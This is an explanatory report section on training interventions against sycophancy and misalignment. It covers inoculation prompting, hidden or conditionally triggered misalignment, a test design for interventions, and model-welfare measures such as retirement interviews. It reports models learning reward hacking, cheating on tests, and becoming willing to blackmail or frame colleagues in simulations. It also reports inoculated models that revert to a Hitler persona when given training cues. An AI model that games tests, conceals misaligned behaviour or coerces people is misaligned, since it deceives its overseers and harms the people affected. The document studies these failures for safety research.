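One explanation for the trade-off is that resisting pressure and using evidence rely on the same parts of the network. Ma and colleagues found that the components behind the two behaviours overlapped substantially. Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, and the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Lee steered Qwen3-4B until it gave up none of its correct answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to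 1.5%.

Lee's other results suggest that the overlap may depend on how long the model can reason. Internal patterns that predicted whether a model would correct a wrong answer also helped predict whether it would abandon a right one, but only when its reply was cut short. If this holds for larger models, some of the trade-off comes from making models answer before they have finished checking. Lee did most of the steering on models that had to answer immediately, so steering may be more selective when a model can reason first.

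### Inoculation prompting

Training examples often teach something useful along with behaviour the developer doesn't want. In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the examples as they are, adds an instruction during training that requests the unwanted behaviour, and removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

Two teams introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on these examples taught the model both habits. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

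Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less to change. Training raises an approved token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.05 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces 1 − *p* from 0.95 to 0.1. The persona selection model leads to the same expectation, because writing Spanish on request isn't evidence of a character who prefers Spanish.

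The technique also limits emergent misalignment, the broad hostility that can follow from training on flawed code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the hostility, though the model still learned to write flawed code. The same instruction worked for two other datasets. A more specific instruction, which said the model's code often contained a subtle error, also worked for flawed code. A control instruction with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not work, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

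In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B on maths conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users even when they were wrong. Stating in each training example that the user's solution was correct reduced this, usually with a small loss of accuracy. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Instructions to praise the user mostly failed to reduce agreement but did reduce praise, which fits the finding that models represent praise and agreement separately.

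Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour. In four of five cases, instructions that brought it out more strongly also tended to prevent it better after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But developers must know in advance which behaviour to prevent, and longer training may weaken the protection.

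In 2026 researchers tested the technique in reinforcement learning, where a model makes its own attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones. Models trained this way may learn reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked nearly every time with the instruction present and almost never after it was removed.

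Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model learned to cheat and became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated tests. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation, it still learned to cheat but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. They cite another team that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in a similar experiment, so the result may depend on the model or the setup.

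Researchers also tried to give the model the same message beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model accepted this view by every measure of stated belief, and defended it in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was *more* misaligned than models that had read no such documents. A developer who judged the intervention by what the model said would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

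More seriously, inoculation may hide a behaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, and inoculated some of them by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The training questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. When later questions asked for the same format, the models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models almost never did. When the prompt also included the training instruction, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

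Other repairs also left hidden misalignment. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations looked safe on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when required to reply in a code template. Training on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards worked much better, reducing that rate to 0.41%. Inoculation also left less hidden misalignment when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers. Given the exact instruction used in training, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training examples.

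Users can type an inoculation instruction written in English, so Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced it with a new token that they removed before use. In a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction had produced misaligned answers 32% of the time. With the new token, the rate was 0.1%. But the method failed on sycophancy. With no instruction in the prompt, the model affirmed 27.4% of users' wrong answers, compared with 17.7% after inoculation in English and 29.8% with no inoculation. Africa and Holmes think that even where the method succeeds, the token hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special token at an earlier stage of training and found that related cues, sometimes even a negated instruction, still raised misalignment.

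These problems matter in practice because, according to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

Human psychology would have been a fair guide to the basic effect of inoculation. In the classic account of induced compliance, people who write an essay under orders have less reason to change their attitude. Similarly, an actor who plays a murderer because the script calls for it doesn't become violent. This analogy suggests why inoculation might work, but it doesn't predict how inoculation fails, since nobody would expect the actor to turn violent on hearing "never play a murderer".

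### A test procedure

The failures above suggest that a test of any intervention should report results for the model before and after the change, on the same questions and with enough room to reason.

1. Pair each message with a matched control of similar length and tone that lacks the element under test. For sycophancy, also pair false challenges with true ones, so that a model can't pass by ignoring everybody.
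2. Alternate the order of the options, because some models nearly always choose the first.
3. Ask the same question inside several different tasks, such as writing a news article and answering a customer's email. If the intervention involved training, include contexts that resemble the training examples and instructions that resemble the inoculation prompt.
4. Test actions as well as answers. A model that says it would ignore a popularity label should also go shopping.
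5. Repeat each test in fresh conversations and use many different questions. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that medical sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. In conversations of several turns, a question that invited sycophancy had about 16 times the odds of an average one, while a highly sycophantic model had 5.6 times the odds of an average one.
6. Check again after the conversation ends, first in a new conversation and then with any stored notes in view. After a change to the weights, repeat the check whenever the model receives further training.

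True and false challenges need careful design because their wording affects what they test. Lee used identical words for both, which tests whether a model can recheck its own work. Ma and colleagues challenged right answers with pressure alone and wrong answers with real evidence, which tests whether a model can tell the two apart. Shapira and colleagues add that a model should not lose marks for following credible but false evidence, since it could not have detected the error.

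The results can mislead. In an invented example, a model abandons 40 of 100 right answers when wrongly challenged and corrects 80 of 100 wrong answers when rightly challenged. After a change meant to reduce sycophancy, it abandons only 15 of the right answers but also corrects only 40 of the wrong ones.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned when wrongly challenged | 40% | 15% |
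| Wrong answers corrected when rightly challenged | 80% | 40% |
| Discrimination (the second figure minus the first) | 40 points | 25 points |
| Final accuracy if 50% of first answers were right | 70% | 62.5% |
| Final accuracy if 80% of first answers were right | 64% | 76% |

The model has become less likely to change its answer, whether the reason is good or bad, and less able to tell the two apart. It has also become less accurate on this test, where half the first answers were right. The first row alone would make the intervention look like a great success.

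The last row shows that stubbornness can still improve accuracy. If more than about 62% of the challenged answers are right, the changed model ends up more accurate because it has more right answers to keep. That share can be much lower than the model's overall accuracy, because people mostly challenge answers that look wrong. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and users challenge 5% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Only 47% of the challenged answers are then right, so the change lowers accuracy even though the model is usually correct.

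A hundred questions of each type are also too few to show that discrimination has fallen. The measured fall is 15 points, but the 95% margin of error is about 17 points if the four groups of results are independent. With 400 questions of each type, the margin would be about 9 points. The current data do show clearly that the model changes its answers less often.

### If models have interests of their own

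So far the only question has been whether an intervention produces the behaviour someone wants. If models have genuine preferences, there may also be a reason to ask what they want. Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. In August 2025 it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, as a last resort. That November it committed to interviewing models before retiring them and recording their preferences, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

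Developers can justify such measures without being confident that models feel anything. The measures require few resources, and if models turn out to have interests that matter, developers will have avoided some harm. On some theories of wellbeing, a being is better off when it gets what it wants, so a model with real desires could have interests even if it had no feelings. The measures also produce useful evidence, because a model that exits a conversation makes a choice with a consequence, whereas an interview only records the preferences it states.

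The evidence from interviews is weak, however. Yamin and colleagues found that many models have significant weaknesses in reporting the preferences their decisions imply, and in most of its welfare interviews Claude Mythos Preview warned that training might have distorted its answers. The developer asking the questions also trained the model. If training can make a model content with almost any treatment, its saying that it is content may show only that the training worked. Philosophers raise a similar worry about people who learn to want only what they can get, but a developer can reshape a model's wants more directly than anyone can reshape a person's.

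Letting a model end a conversation can harm the user. Someone in distress may be abusive and still need help, so Anthropic told its models not to leave when a user might be in immediate danger. A model could also mistake a heated argument or violent fiction for abuse. Critics can also object that both measures encourage users to believe that models suffer before anyone has good evidence that they do. It is also unclear whom an exit protects on the role-play view, since the character who receives the abuse lasts only as long as the conversation.

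These objections are stronger reasons not to rely on the interviews than not to hold them. Interviews take little effort, and developers could make them more informative by using the test procedure above, with different interviewers, neutral and leading questions, and choices that the model must then act on. Giving a model a limited option to end abusive conversations is also easy to defend while users can start new ones. To learn whether the model's use of that option reflects a preference about abuse, researchers could offer it in matched conversations where the same hostile words are aimed at the model, appear in a novel it is editing, or come from a user who needs urgent help. A model that left all three equally often would be reacting to the words themselves.
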